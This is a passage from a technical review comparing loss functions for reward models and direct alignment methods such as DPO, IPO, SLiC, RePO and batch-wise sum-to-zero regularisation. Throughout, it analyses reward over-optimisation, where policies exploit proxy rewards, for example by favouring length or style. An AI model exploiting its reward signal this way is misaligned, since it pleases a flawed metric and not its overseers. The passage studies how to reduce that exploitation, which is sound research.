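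The Skywork data makes this mistake likely. In one part, Llama 3.1 models with 70 or 405 billion parameters wrote both responses, while in another, some responses came from models as small as 8 billion parameters. A chat benchmark then compares good responses with bad ones, but the pointwise score partly reflects the strength of the responses each kind was paired with in training. On safety prompts, though, refusing to help with a bomb is right whatever the other response says, so the loss can sensibly train the model to give the refusal a positive score. The pointwise loss had the highest Safety score of the eight losses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't explain its failure on Chat, so this explanation is inferred from the formula and the data.

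It would also resolve a conflict with Sun and colleagues, who split comparisons into separate winners and losers and found that the same kind of loss often beat the Bradley-Terry model. A single language model wrote their responses to each set of prompts, so opponents were of similar strength. Squared-loss scores also depend on the opponents in the dataset, though less severely, and the squared loss ranked second-lowest on Chat.

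The experiment is a weak test of restraint for two reasons. First, Liu, Zeng and colleagues do not give the values of m and γ alongside the scores, and these values determine how restrained a loss is. The hinge loss would produce very different margins with m = 1 and m = 10. Second, nearly three-quarters of the pairs come from collections that pair the highest and lowest of five responses, as scored by another reward model. Such pairs are rarely close, and losses differ less in accuracy when few pairs are close.

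### Contamination and what accuracy can show

The maintainers of RewardBench told Liu, Zeng and colleagues that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Such overlap would normally inflate the scores, but when the team removed the affected pairs and retrained with the logistic loss, the average rose from 93.8 to 94.3. They suspect that the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. Removing these pairs, about 6% of the data, raised the average by as much as the gap between the logistic and hinge losses.

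After more filtering and with other pairs added, the same kind of model reached 96.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues chose not to release it because they wanted to test it further in RLHF. They said it was unclear whether the high scores meant better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues found another reason for doubt when they compared their best model with Skywork's on Chat Hard. The two models scored within about two points of each other on the parts labelled by humans, but Skywork's led by 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included judgements by GPT-4, so its model may have learned GPT-4's preferences. No two losses in the Skywork table differ by that much on Chat Hard.

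These benchmarks can test whether a loss damages the ranking of ordinary responses. The pointwise loss damaged it on chat, while the hinge and focal losses barely changed it. The benchmarks cannot show whether a loss reduces over-optimisation, because accuracy ignores the size of the scores and nobody trained a policy against the eight models. The benchmark responses are also fixed, whereas a policy trained to raise its score will produce different ones. A reward model could rate those far too highly and still keep its 93% accuracy on RewardBench.

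### Margins set without human grades

Several later methods keep the margin term but calculate it automatically, since grades from labellers cost extra. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) bases the term on the reward model's own confidence and reports better accuracy and better results on later tasks. *APLOT* (2025) calculates it with optimal transport, a method for comparing distributions. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers it from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger.

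*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "margin" in a different sense. Its "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10. These numbers are weights, like those in the scaled loss, not required gaps between the two rewards.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, describe an adaptive margin for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their reward model keeps the layer that predicts words, so it can measure how surprising each response is. The margin term is

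M = surprise at the rejected response - surprise at the preferred response,

where surprise is the negative log probability of the response's words. If the model already finds the preferred response much more natural, M is large and the loss demands a wide margin. If it finds the rejected response more natural, M is negative and the loss asks for less than the plain logistic loss would. So this method restrains margins on pairs that the model doubts, and widens them on pairs where it is already confident.

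That helps if the doubted pairs are mislabelled. But, like a bounded loss, it also makes the reward model rely on its own earlier predictions, so a correct label that contradicts them has less influence. Surprise, as defined in the paper, is summed over all the words, so a rejected response can produce a large M merely because it is long.

Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model in ranking preferences. They then used the reward model's scores to train a policy with DPO, and the policy achieved the best results on two role-playing benchmarks, one of them their own. Both results come from the full method, which also adds training pairs drawn from 20,000 unlabelled ones and rewrites some of the weaker responses, so they do not isolate the effect of the margin term.

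Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter the training data and keep the loss unchanged. They train an initial reward model, use it to calculate the size of the margin on every training pair, and train a new reward model only on pairs with large and consistent margins. The labels on the discarded pairs seem less reliable. When GPT-4 judged a sample of 512 pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the original label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest margins, and on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest.

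Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They want the loss on a single label to match the loss averaged over many labellers, and conclude that this favours pairs with wide agreement. But their formula multiplies an average involving the agreement p by an average involving the margin Δ, which treats the two as unrelated even though they calculate p from Δ. Without that assumption, the mismatch on a single pair is Δ/(1 + e^Δ). This is zero for a tie, highest at a margin of about 1.3, and small again for wide margins, so it gives no reason to discard ties.

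They also report higher "calibrated accuracy", which they calculate by converting the reward model's test margins into probabilities. Larger margins can raise this number even if the model ranks no more pairs correctly.

Lin and colleagues trained policies with PPO, starting from three language models. GPT-4 preferred the policies whose reward models had learned from data with the close pairs filtered out. This is some evidence against limiting margins, because close pairs teach a reward model to keep some margins small. But the filter also discards many doubtful labels, and cleaner labels could improve the policy even if the larger margins did some harm.

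## Logistic, hinge and squared losses compared in direct alignment

Direct alignment skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning, so testing how each loss affects a policy takes less compute. Researchers can try several losses at several strengths and record how the policy's answers improve and then get worse.

### One loss for the reward and the policy

DPO scores each response by the policy's own probabilities. Apart from a constant that cancels in every comparison, the score is

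β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

Researchers call this the implicit reward. It is high for responses that the policy writes more often than the reference policy does. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, let

ρ = log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] - log[π(l)/π_ref(l)].

The margin Δ is then βρ, and the policy has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e^ρ.

In direct alignment, the margin can widen only if the policy changes, so the loss also determines how far the policy moves. With a separate reward model, the margin can widen without changing the policy. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the squared loss.

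| Method | Loss | At ρ = 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(-βρ)) | still falling |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 - βρ) | goes flat |
| IPO | (βρ - 1)² | starts to rise |

None of these formulas contains a KL term. β only scales ρ, and so determines the gap, 1/β, at which the hinge loss becomes flat and the squared loss starts to rise. This gap is 10 when β is 0.1 and 100 when β is 0.01.

Papers define these losses differently. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain that SLiC's margin originally left out the reference policy and that later researchers added it. They also write IPO's target gap as 1/(2τ), with τ in the role of β, which is half the gap of a 1/β target when τ and β have the same value.

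### The argument for IPO

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed IPO as an alternative to DPO. They objected that when everyone prefers the same response in a pair, the logistic loss has no finite best margin. Since ρ is the margin divided by β, it has no finite best value either. The loss therefore keeps pushing the policy towards never writing the rejected response. β no longer provides the KL restraint it was meant to, because raising it even tenfold only slows this process.

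Ordinary RLHF has some protection against this. The reward model usually learns finite margins, so the reward is traded off against the KL penalty for moving the policy further. According to Calandriello and colleagues, DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model, and it may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer.

IPO changes what the policy maximises. The reward for a response becomes the probability that it beats a response drawn from the dataset, and the best policy is

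π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(win rate of y/τ) / Z.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the policy can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/τ), however many labellers agree. If the dataset contains only two equally common responses and one always beats the other, their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25 (counting a response against itself as a draw). Dividing the difference of 0.5 by τ gives the target of 1/(2τ).

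This table converts the best margins for each loss into values of ρ, with β at 0.1.

| Share preferring the first response | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.1 | 22 | no finite value |
| SLiC | 10 | 10 | 10 or more |
| IPO | 2 | 8 | 10 |

At 90% agreement, the best DPO policy multiplies the odds by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, and the best IPO policy by about 3,000. SLiC raises the odds less than DPO does on that pair, but more on the pair with 60% agreement, where SLiC multiplies them by 22,000 and DPO by 58.

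Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the argument with examples, one of which Tang and colleagues repeated with six losses. In it, a policy chooses among three responses, A, B and C. In the dataset, A is always preferred to B and C, and B is always preferred to C. The reference policy chooses each response a third of the time. With β at 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all drove the policy towards always choosing A. The hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses kept it closer to the reference. According to the formulas, IPO should settle at 56% for A, 29% for B and 15% for C, and SLiC's loss first reaches zero at 67%, 24% and 9%.

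### What restraint did to the curve

Tang and colleagues predicted from the shapes of the losses that the hinge and squared losses would restrain a policy more than the logistic loss at the same β. Their quadratic approximation implies that, near the reference policy, DPO with β = 1 behaves like IPO with β = 0.5.

They also explain why any such restraint is loose. The gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of the average of ρ²/2 if the pairs are sampled from the policy itself. Direct alignment uses pairs from a fixed dataset instead, so it limits the policy's movement on those responses and affects other responses only indirectly. In their summarisation runs, the KL divergence and the average of ρ²/2 rose together while the policy stayed near its starting point, but were less closely related when β was small and the policy moved quickly.

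To measure the effect on quality, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of summaries and used it as the gold judge. They relabelled the dataset with it, then trained much smaller policies on the new labels with each of the six losses, over a wide range of β. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000 and recorded each one's KL divergence and win rate against a fixed strong policy.

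Every loss showed the rise and fall typical of over-optimisation. When the researchers pooled the checkpoints for each loss, the curves looked alike, with similar peaks at about the same KL divergence. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. At large β, the KL divergence was lowest with the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher with the hinge loss, and highest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. At small β, the losses hardly differed.

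The prediction about restraint was mostly right, but restraint did not produce a better policy. A squared loss with a small β reached about the same quality as a logistic loss with a larger β. In a further test with the original human labels and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, peak quality was again similar across losses, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

### Three losses on Reddit summaries

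*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the most detailed comparison of DPO, SLiC and IPO. The researchers used Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They fine-tuned each model on example summaries, then trained it for one pass over the comparisons with each loss at seven values of β. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, randomising the order within each pair. They also tested four intermediate checkpoints from every run.

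Over-optimisation occurred with all three losses. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, win rates rose and then dropped. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the runs with the lowest β performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. Over-optimisation therefore did not require repeated passes over the same comparisons.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference than the larger models did. They also reached lower win rates, which began to fall almost at once, whereas those of the larger models began to fall later.

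DPO and SLiC performed alike. IPO ended at lower KL divergences for the same β and was less prone to decline. At 6.9 billion parameters, it hardly over-optimised. This is the best evidence from direct alignment that penalising large margins helps.

The same β is a tighter limit for IPO than for DPO, though, so the seven IPO runs may have covered only the safer part of the curve. Crediting the squared loss itself would require evidence that IPO's summaries are better than DPO's at the same KL divergence, and Tang and colleagues found little difference there. The estimates are also noisy, because with 256 posts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so only a fairly large gap can separate two runs. A check with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and Anthropic's dialogue data showed the same rise and fall for DPO and SLiC but did not include IPO.

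The shape of the decline is also uncertain, because the functional form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n fitted the win rates about as well as the one they used for reinforcement learning.

### Why the hinge loss did no better

If it were enough to stop pushing well-separated pairs further apart, SLiC should have over-optimised less than DPO but more than IPO. The researchers don't explain why it didn't, but the loss formulas suggest some reasons.

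The hinge loss has a constant slope until ρ reaches 1/β, so it does nothing to restrain a pair before then. With β at 0.05, that means a gap of 20, or odds multiplied by 485 million. The logistic slope has fallen by almost half by that point. In one pass over the data, many pairs may never reach the flat part of the hinge loss. The runs with the smallest β, which are the most likely to over-optimise, need the largest gap to reach it.

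Disagreement between labellers reduces the difference further, because the hinge loss combines restraint on the clear pairs with extra movement on the contested ones.

If training on other pairs carries a pair past the target, the squared loss pulls it back but the hinge loss does not. If this last reason is the important one, restraining a policy requires a two-sided loss, and a loss that only flattens past the target is not enough. These experiments did not measure how many pairs passed the target, so we cannot tell from the data which reason matters most.

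### Where the probability goes

Direct alignment has no separate reward model to exploit and usually scores no new responses, so its decline in quality needs a different explanation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* attributes it to how weakly the preference comparisons constrain the model.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that produces A and B half the time each has the lowest possible loss. So does a policy that produces A 1% of the time, B 1% and C 98%, because C was never compared with anything and the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The example in the paper uses DPO, but the two policies also have equal loss under the hinge and squared losses, and under any other loss on the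 margin. An explicit KL penalty would distinguish them, since the first policy's divergence from the reference is 0.41 nats and the second's is 0.99.

Real datasets cover a minute share of the possible responses, which leaves many where the same fault could occur. The researchers looked for it in a small decision tree. Their policy was a recurrent network, trained on three example paths for fine-tuning and a single preference between two paths. With each of the three losses, the network moved a substantial share of its probability onto paths absent from the preference data. Repeated DPO runs moved it to different paths. Using only one preference deliberately exaggerates the problem, but the experiment shows that the problem does not depend on anything specific to language.

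In the language models, the probability of the preferred summaries fell during training. Some of this fall is harmless, because fine-tuning had already made the reference policy likely to write summaries like the preferred ones, and almost any movement away from that policy makes them less likely. Win rates improved as this probability began to fall, and declined only when it fell further.

Response length partly determined what the policies learned to favour. Length predicted a response's implicit reward better for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and better under tight KL limits than loose ones. Adding a length correction to DPO changed the curve but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

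For DPO and SLiC, the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no relationship with the policy's win rate. For IPO, the two had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both; the correlation vanished among models of the same size. The value of the loss predicted win rate no better. A developer who used either number to choose a checkpoint could easily pick one whose win rate had already declined.

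### Wider gaps and worse answers

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied margins directly in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. The public part of their data was 62,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They used a proprietary reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

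The runs with the widest gaps between preferred and rejected responses did not perform best, and very wide gaps went with worse answers. This was clearest for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the UltraFeedback data. IPO's squared loss rises once the gap passes its target of 1/β, but this did not prevent a decline in every setting. The researchers varied the target, and a distant target still permits a large gap.

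Shi and colleagues also found two signs of trouble that don't require a judge. With DPO and IPO, the model at first spread probability more evenly over the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), then less evenly, often from about the time its win rate began to fall. In the hinge runs, the probability kept getting more even, but the ten tokens' total probability fell, so the output became more random. They warn that this can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

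The hinge result is hard to compare with the Pythia one because Shi and colleagues left the reference policy out of the main hinge term, averaged log probabilities over tokens and added a term that keeps the preferred response likely. They also found that models that gave higher probability to the preferred responses answered factual questions better, even where their answers to open-ended prompts were worse.

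### RePO and a sharper cutoff

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, make a stronger case for the hinge. They take the margin from SimPO, an earlier method that uses no reference policy. It is the average log probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. SimPO applies a logistic loss to β(M - γ), where M is this margin and γ is a target. RePO replaces it with

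max(0, γ - M),

which has no β. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a target of 0.4 means a difference of 80 in total log probability.

In SimPO, β controls how sharply a pair's weight in the gradient falls around the target. At β = 1, a pair 0.5 short of the target gets a weight of 0.62, and a pair 0.5 past it gets 0.38. At β = 10, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and as β approaches infinity they approach RePO's 1 and 0. With γ fixed, Wu and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10 and found that SimPO kept improving until it roughly matched RePO. This supports the idea that training should ignore well-separated pairs. In a RePO run with γ at 0.4, the share of pairs past the target rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400, so about half the data had no direct effect on the model's parameters.

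Stopping early enough also matters. Wu and colleagues tried six targets between 0 and 1 on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and win rates rose and then fell as the target grew. Lowering the target from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed. These runs show that a hinge loss can over-optimise when its target is too high, but they don't establish that it over-optimises less than a logistic loss, because Wu and colleagues tracked the average margin instead of the KL divergence and gave no matching curve for SimPO.

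Their benchmark results compare each method at the best settings they found. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test, adjusted for answer length. The two Llama columns differ in the reward model that ranked the training responses.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, newer data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| SLiC | 26.9% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
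| IPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 22.3% | 62.6% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

IPO did worse than DPO in three of the four columns. It was less prone to decline among the Pythia models, but this does not seem to give it a better peak.

SLiC and RePO both use a hinge, yet RePO beat SLiC by up to 24 points. That gap must come from other differences, such as averaging over tokens and an extra term in SLiC. Changing only the loss had smaller effects. RePO beat SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Wu and colleagues also kept DPO's margin, including the reference policy, and replaced the logistic loss with a hinge. The win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama with the newer data and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma. This is the cleanest evidence for the hinge loss, and it disagrees mildly with the Pythia result. A carefully tuned target may explain the disagreement.

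### From implicit rewards to separate reward models

Calandriello and colleagues tested a version of direct alignment that is closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on the Reddit summaries. A 770-million-parameter policy then generated two new summaries of each article, and the preference model estimated the probability that each was better. The policy's loss was an average over the two possible labels, weighted by those probabilities. The researchers chose the best β and checkpoint for each method and repeated the training with three seeds.

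With PaLM 2 as the judge, IPO's summaries beat DPO's 60.8% of the time and SLiC's equally often, while DPO and SLiC were level. Tang and colleagues had found no such advantage for the squared loss with a fixed dataset, but their analysis suggests why fresh summaries could change the result. When the pairs come from the policy, the squared term in IPO's loss has the same gradient as the KL divergence, so the term restrains the policy on the responses the policy actually generates. Calandriello and colleagues instead stress that online IPO finds a policy that no other policy can beat on average, once the KL penalty is included. They tried only five widely spaced values of β and compared only the best checkpoints, so their result measures peak quality and not the decline after it.

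In theory, findings like these should carry over to separately trained reward models. Tang and colleagues prove that fully minimising a direct alignment loss gives the same policy as training a reward model to fully minimise that loss, then finding the best policy for its scores under the KL penalty. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can assign any value to any response, and that both are fully optimised, which real networks are not.

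In practice, using a separate reward model differs greatly from direct alignment. With a separate reward model, the developer can keep the policy closer to the reference simply by raising β, and the KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses throughout reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation depends on the scores the reward model gives to new responses, whereas in direct alignment it depends on which responses gain probability as the language model trains on existing ones. A squared loss could therefore reduce over-optimisation in one setting and not the other.

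Even the online experiment does not settle this, because Calandriello and colleagues used the same preference model for IPO, DPO and SLiC and varied only the loss used to train the policy.

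## Penalties on extreme scores added to the logistic loss

To discourage extreme scores, a developer can add a penalty to the reward model's logistic loss. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, then trained policies against reward models with and without the penalty.

The paper uses "over-optimisation" differently from Gao and colleagues. By its definition, a reward model over-optimises when it becomes more accurate on data like its training set and less accurate on other data. Most researchers would call this overfitting, and it involves no policy. It still matters for RLHF, because a policy in training generates responses that the reward model has never seen. Most of the paper's experiments measure only the reward model, and the later ones test the effect on a policy.

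### How logistic training lengthens hidden states

A language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. A reward model's last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is

r = W · h = |W| × |h| × cos ψ,

where |h| is the norm (length) of the hidden state and ψ is the angle between h and the weights W. A score can therefore be extreme because the hidden state points along W or because the hidden state is long.

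The logistic loss pushes the preferred response's hidden state along W and the rejected response's hidden state in the opposite direction. The strength of each push is proportional to 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the reward margin, and never reaches zero. Once the hidden states point the right way, the network can keep lowering the loss by lengthening them. Doubling both norms doubles the margin without changing the ranking.

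Hong and colleagues found that the norms spread out during logistic training, and that their range differed between familiar and unfamiliar data. They conclude that this spread is the main cause of poor generalisation, but they measured only a correlation. A network that overfits for some other reason might also have uneven norms.

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) finds a different fault in the same gradient. The change that one pair makes to W is proportional to

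(h_w - h_l) / (1 + e^Δ),

so it depends on how far apart the two hidden states are as well as on how wrong the prediction is. Suppose a reward model ranks two similar responses the wrong way round, with a margin of -1 and a distance of 1 between their hidden states. The pair's pull on W has a size of 0.73. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a margin of 2, but whose hidden states are 10 apart, has a pull of 1.19. The paper's remedy, NormBT, adjusts each pair's update for this distance, and it improved reward models across several base models and datasets. NormBT is meant to help the model learn from fine distinctions and does not penalise large scores. If distance is the main fault, a developer could fix it without restraining scores at all.

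### What a sum-to-zero penalty restrains

Hong and colleagues call their penalty batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). Apart from a constant that depends on the batch size, the loss for each batch of training pairs is

average of log(1 + e^(-Δ)) + λ × (sum of all scores in the batch)².

The penalty on the squared sum of scores is described as constraining extreme scores, but scores of +10 and -10 add up to zero, so a pair with a margin of 20 can incur no penalty. The penalty's gradient is also the same for every score in the batch, so it pushes all the scores up or down together, which does not change the logistic loss.

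Hong and colleagues give a different gradient for the penalty, one proportional to each response's own score. The gradient would have this form if the penalty summed the squares of the scores instead of squaring their sum. Such a penalty would limit margins directly. If both terms average over pairs and every label agrees, the best margin would be finite, about 5.8 at λ = 0.001 and 3.9 at λ = 0.01. Hong and colleagues rely on this gradient to explain why BSR prevents extreme scores, so their explanation does not apply to a penalty on the sum.

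A penalty on the sum could still restrain some outliers, because the batches are random. Let s be the sum of the two scores in a pair. For batches of n randomly chosen pairs, the average squared total is

n × average of s² + n(n - 1) × (average of s)².

With Hong and colleagues' batches of 128, the second term has by far the larger weight and quickly pulls the overall average to zero. After that, the only way to lower the penalty is to bring each pair's own sum closer to zero. Scores of +18 and -2 have a margin of 20 and a sum of 16, so the penalty pushes them towards +10 and -10, which keeps the margin at 20 but lowers the largest score.

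This could help reinforcement learning indirectly, through features that both responses in a pair share, although adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose both responses to one prompt have 100 words and both responses to another have 500. A reward model could add a point for every 100 words without affecting either margin, so the logistic loss would not discourage it. The pair sums would differ by 8, and the penalty would push the reward for length towards zero. A policy that later learned to write longer responses would then gain less from doing so. The penalty could therefore change how the reward model ranks new responses without changing the training margins.

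*BaseReward* (2025), which develops a reward model for images and text, tests the same idea on each pair separately. Its penalty is the average of (r_w + r_l)², which BSR amounts to once the scores average zero. The researchers tried weights from 0 to 0.1, and separately tried dividing scores by the logarithm of the response's length. They left both out of their default training. This suggests that centring the scores does not reliably help, though it doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, who used different data and models.

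### Four tests on familiar and unfamiliar data

To test generalisation, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of responses to 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, written by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They trained reward models from two Llama 3.2 and two Qwen2.5 models on these labels, with four random seeds each, and tested them in four conditions:

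- the training prompts, with further responses from the same language models;
- new prompts, with responses from the same language models;
- the training prompts, with responses from four language models absent from the training data;
- new prompts and new language models together.

Hong and colleagues compared BSR with the logistic loss and three other losses. The first is the hinge loss. The second divides the margin by √(r_w² + r_l²) before applying the logistic loss, so the scale of the scores has no effect. The third adds a pointwise loss to the logistic loss, to push the scores of preferred responses further above zero and those of rejected responses further below. They expected the third to do badly because it encourages more extreme scores.

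These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The others show Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.6 means 80% of pairs are in the right order.

| Loss | Familiar data | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 84.8% | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
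| Hinge | 84.6% | 0.683 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| Scale removed | 81.6% | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Logistic and pointwise | 83.8% | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.585 |
| Logistic with BSR | 84.9% | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |

BSR had the highest τ in all three unfamiliar conditions for all four models, but the gains were small. When prompts and response models were both new, τ rose by 0.014 and 0.022 for the Llama models and by 0.001 and 0.024 for the Qwen models. The largest of these gains is equivalent to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

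Responses from new language models were the hardest test and the closest to RLHF, where the policy's style keeps changing. For the Llama model in the table, BSR was somewhat better than the logistic loss throughout, but on new prompts, switching to responses from new models lowered τ about as much with either loss, by 0.070 with the logistic loss and 0.071 with BSR.

Results for the other losses give mixed support to Hong and colleagues' diagnosis that growing norms cause the problem. The pointwise addition did worse than the logistic loss in every condition, as they predicted, but this could also be due to the dependence on opponents that may have hurt the pointwise loss in the Skywork comparison. On entirely new data, the hinge loss did better than the logistic loss for the two Llama models and worse for the two Qwen models. Hong and colleagues take its occasional wins as evidence for their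 diagnosis, but the cases where it did worse count equally against it.

### Policies trained against the penalised reward model

Hong and colleagues tested over-optimisation in the usual sense most directly with the reward models built from Qwen2.5 3B. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each reward model for five epochs and tracked the policy's gold score from ArmoRM. For training they used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler alternative to PPO. With their settings, RLOO samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy using the difference between their scores, so any constant added to both scores cancels out.

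Both policies kept raising their own reward model's score. The gold score also rose throughout with BSR, but levelled off in the second half of training with the plain logistic loss. That levelling off is what one would expect near the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, and the difference favours the penalty. However, the gold score did not fall with the plain loss, and most of the improvement with either reward model came in the first half of training. In the second half, both gold scores were above about 0.85 on a scale normalised to a maximum of 1.

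The policy trained on the logistic scores jumped early to a KL divergence of about 7.5 from the reference policy, while the other moved away more steadily. Hong and colleagues plot the gold score against training time rather than KL divergence, so the logistic policy's gold score may have levelled off simply because that policy had moved further from the reference.

The size of the scores does not obviously explain the difference. During training, the logistic reward model's scores ranged from roughly 1 to 3, and the penalised model's from roughly -0.75 to 1. The centre moved by about two points, but the width barely changed. A penalty on the sum should have this effect, which suggests that any benefit came from a change in which responses scored highly.

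Hong and colleagues then tried BSR on a larger reward model, training Llama 3.1 8B on Skywork's preference data with three values of λ. They used Skywork's published reward model as the baseline without a penalty. They tested accuracy on RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses as well as their correctness. The response with the more elaborate style is the worse one in hard pairs and the better one in easy pairs.

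| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The paper's headline gain of over 5% on complex tasks is on the hard pairs. The penalised models lost about as much accuracy on the easy pairs, so their overall accuracy did not change. A reward model that relied less on style would show this pattern. Relying less on style could improve RLHF, because a policy can exploit a preference for style far more easily than it can become more correct. Hong and colleagues also cite a finding by RM-Bench's developers that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts a policy's quality, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

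They chose λ = 0.001 for reinforcement learning, again with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained on Skywork's scores | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained on scores with BSR | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The reported 7% increase in win rate is relative. The absolute increase is 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts, which is too small to show that one policy is better. The 40% reduction in length is relative to the policy before reinforcement learning, and the reduction relative to the Skywork-trained policy is 39%.

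The change in length is the more informative result. The policy trained against the penalised model moved a long way towards shorter answers, and the smaller scores under BSR do not explain this. Both policies trained with β at 0.05, but the Skywork model's scores moved over a range of about six points during training and the penalised model's over about two. Smaller scores at the same β act like a stronger KL penalty, which would have kept the policy close to its starting point, with responses of about 2,200 characters. The two reward models must therefore have ranked long and short responses differently. The penalty may have caused this by discouraging rewards for features that paired responses share, as in the length example above. Skywork trained its model separately, though, so other differences in training could also be responsible.

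### Penalties on hidden states and paraphrases

If unstable hidden states are the problem, a developer can regularise them without penalising the scores. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the layer that predicts words, which developers normally remove, and trains it alongside the score with extra text-generation losses. Both layers use the same hidden states, so training can't shape those states purely to separate the training pairs; they must also remain useful for predicting text. The paper reports much better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and less over-optimisation. The method doesn't limit scores directly, so if the result holds, extreme scores may be a symptom of poor hidden states rather than the problem that needs fixing.

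*reWordBench* (2025) uses a regulariser that penalises a reward model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. A score of 10 incurs no penalty if the paraphrase also gets 10, but a large one if the paraphrase gets 2. The penalty therefore targets scores that depend on superficial wording, which are the ones a policy is most likely to exploit. The resulting reward models were also more robust to other kinds of rewording. When they were used for alignment, a language model judge preferred the outputs to those obtained with a standard reward model.

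### Restraint only where the reward model is uncertain

Shrinking every score treats a well-supported 10 the same as a 10 that is high by chance. Halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling β, but lowering only the doubtful score, for example from 10 to 4, changes the ranking. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response, so penalties on uncertainty can help it as well as reinforcement learning.

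The usual way to measure uncertainty is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Where they disagree about a response, at least some must be wrong. Developers have combined the scores by averaging them, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules from one formula. It imagines an adversary who may choose less favourable scores than the ensemble's, at a price for departing from them. The worst the adversary can do is

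-β log(average of e^(-r/β)),

and the developer uses this number as the reward. A large β makes departures expensive and gives the plain average. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the ensemble's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the formula gives exactly μ - v/(2β).

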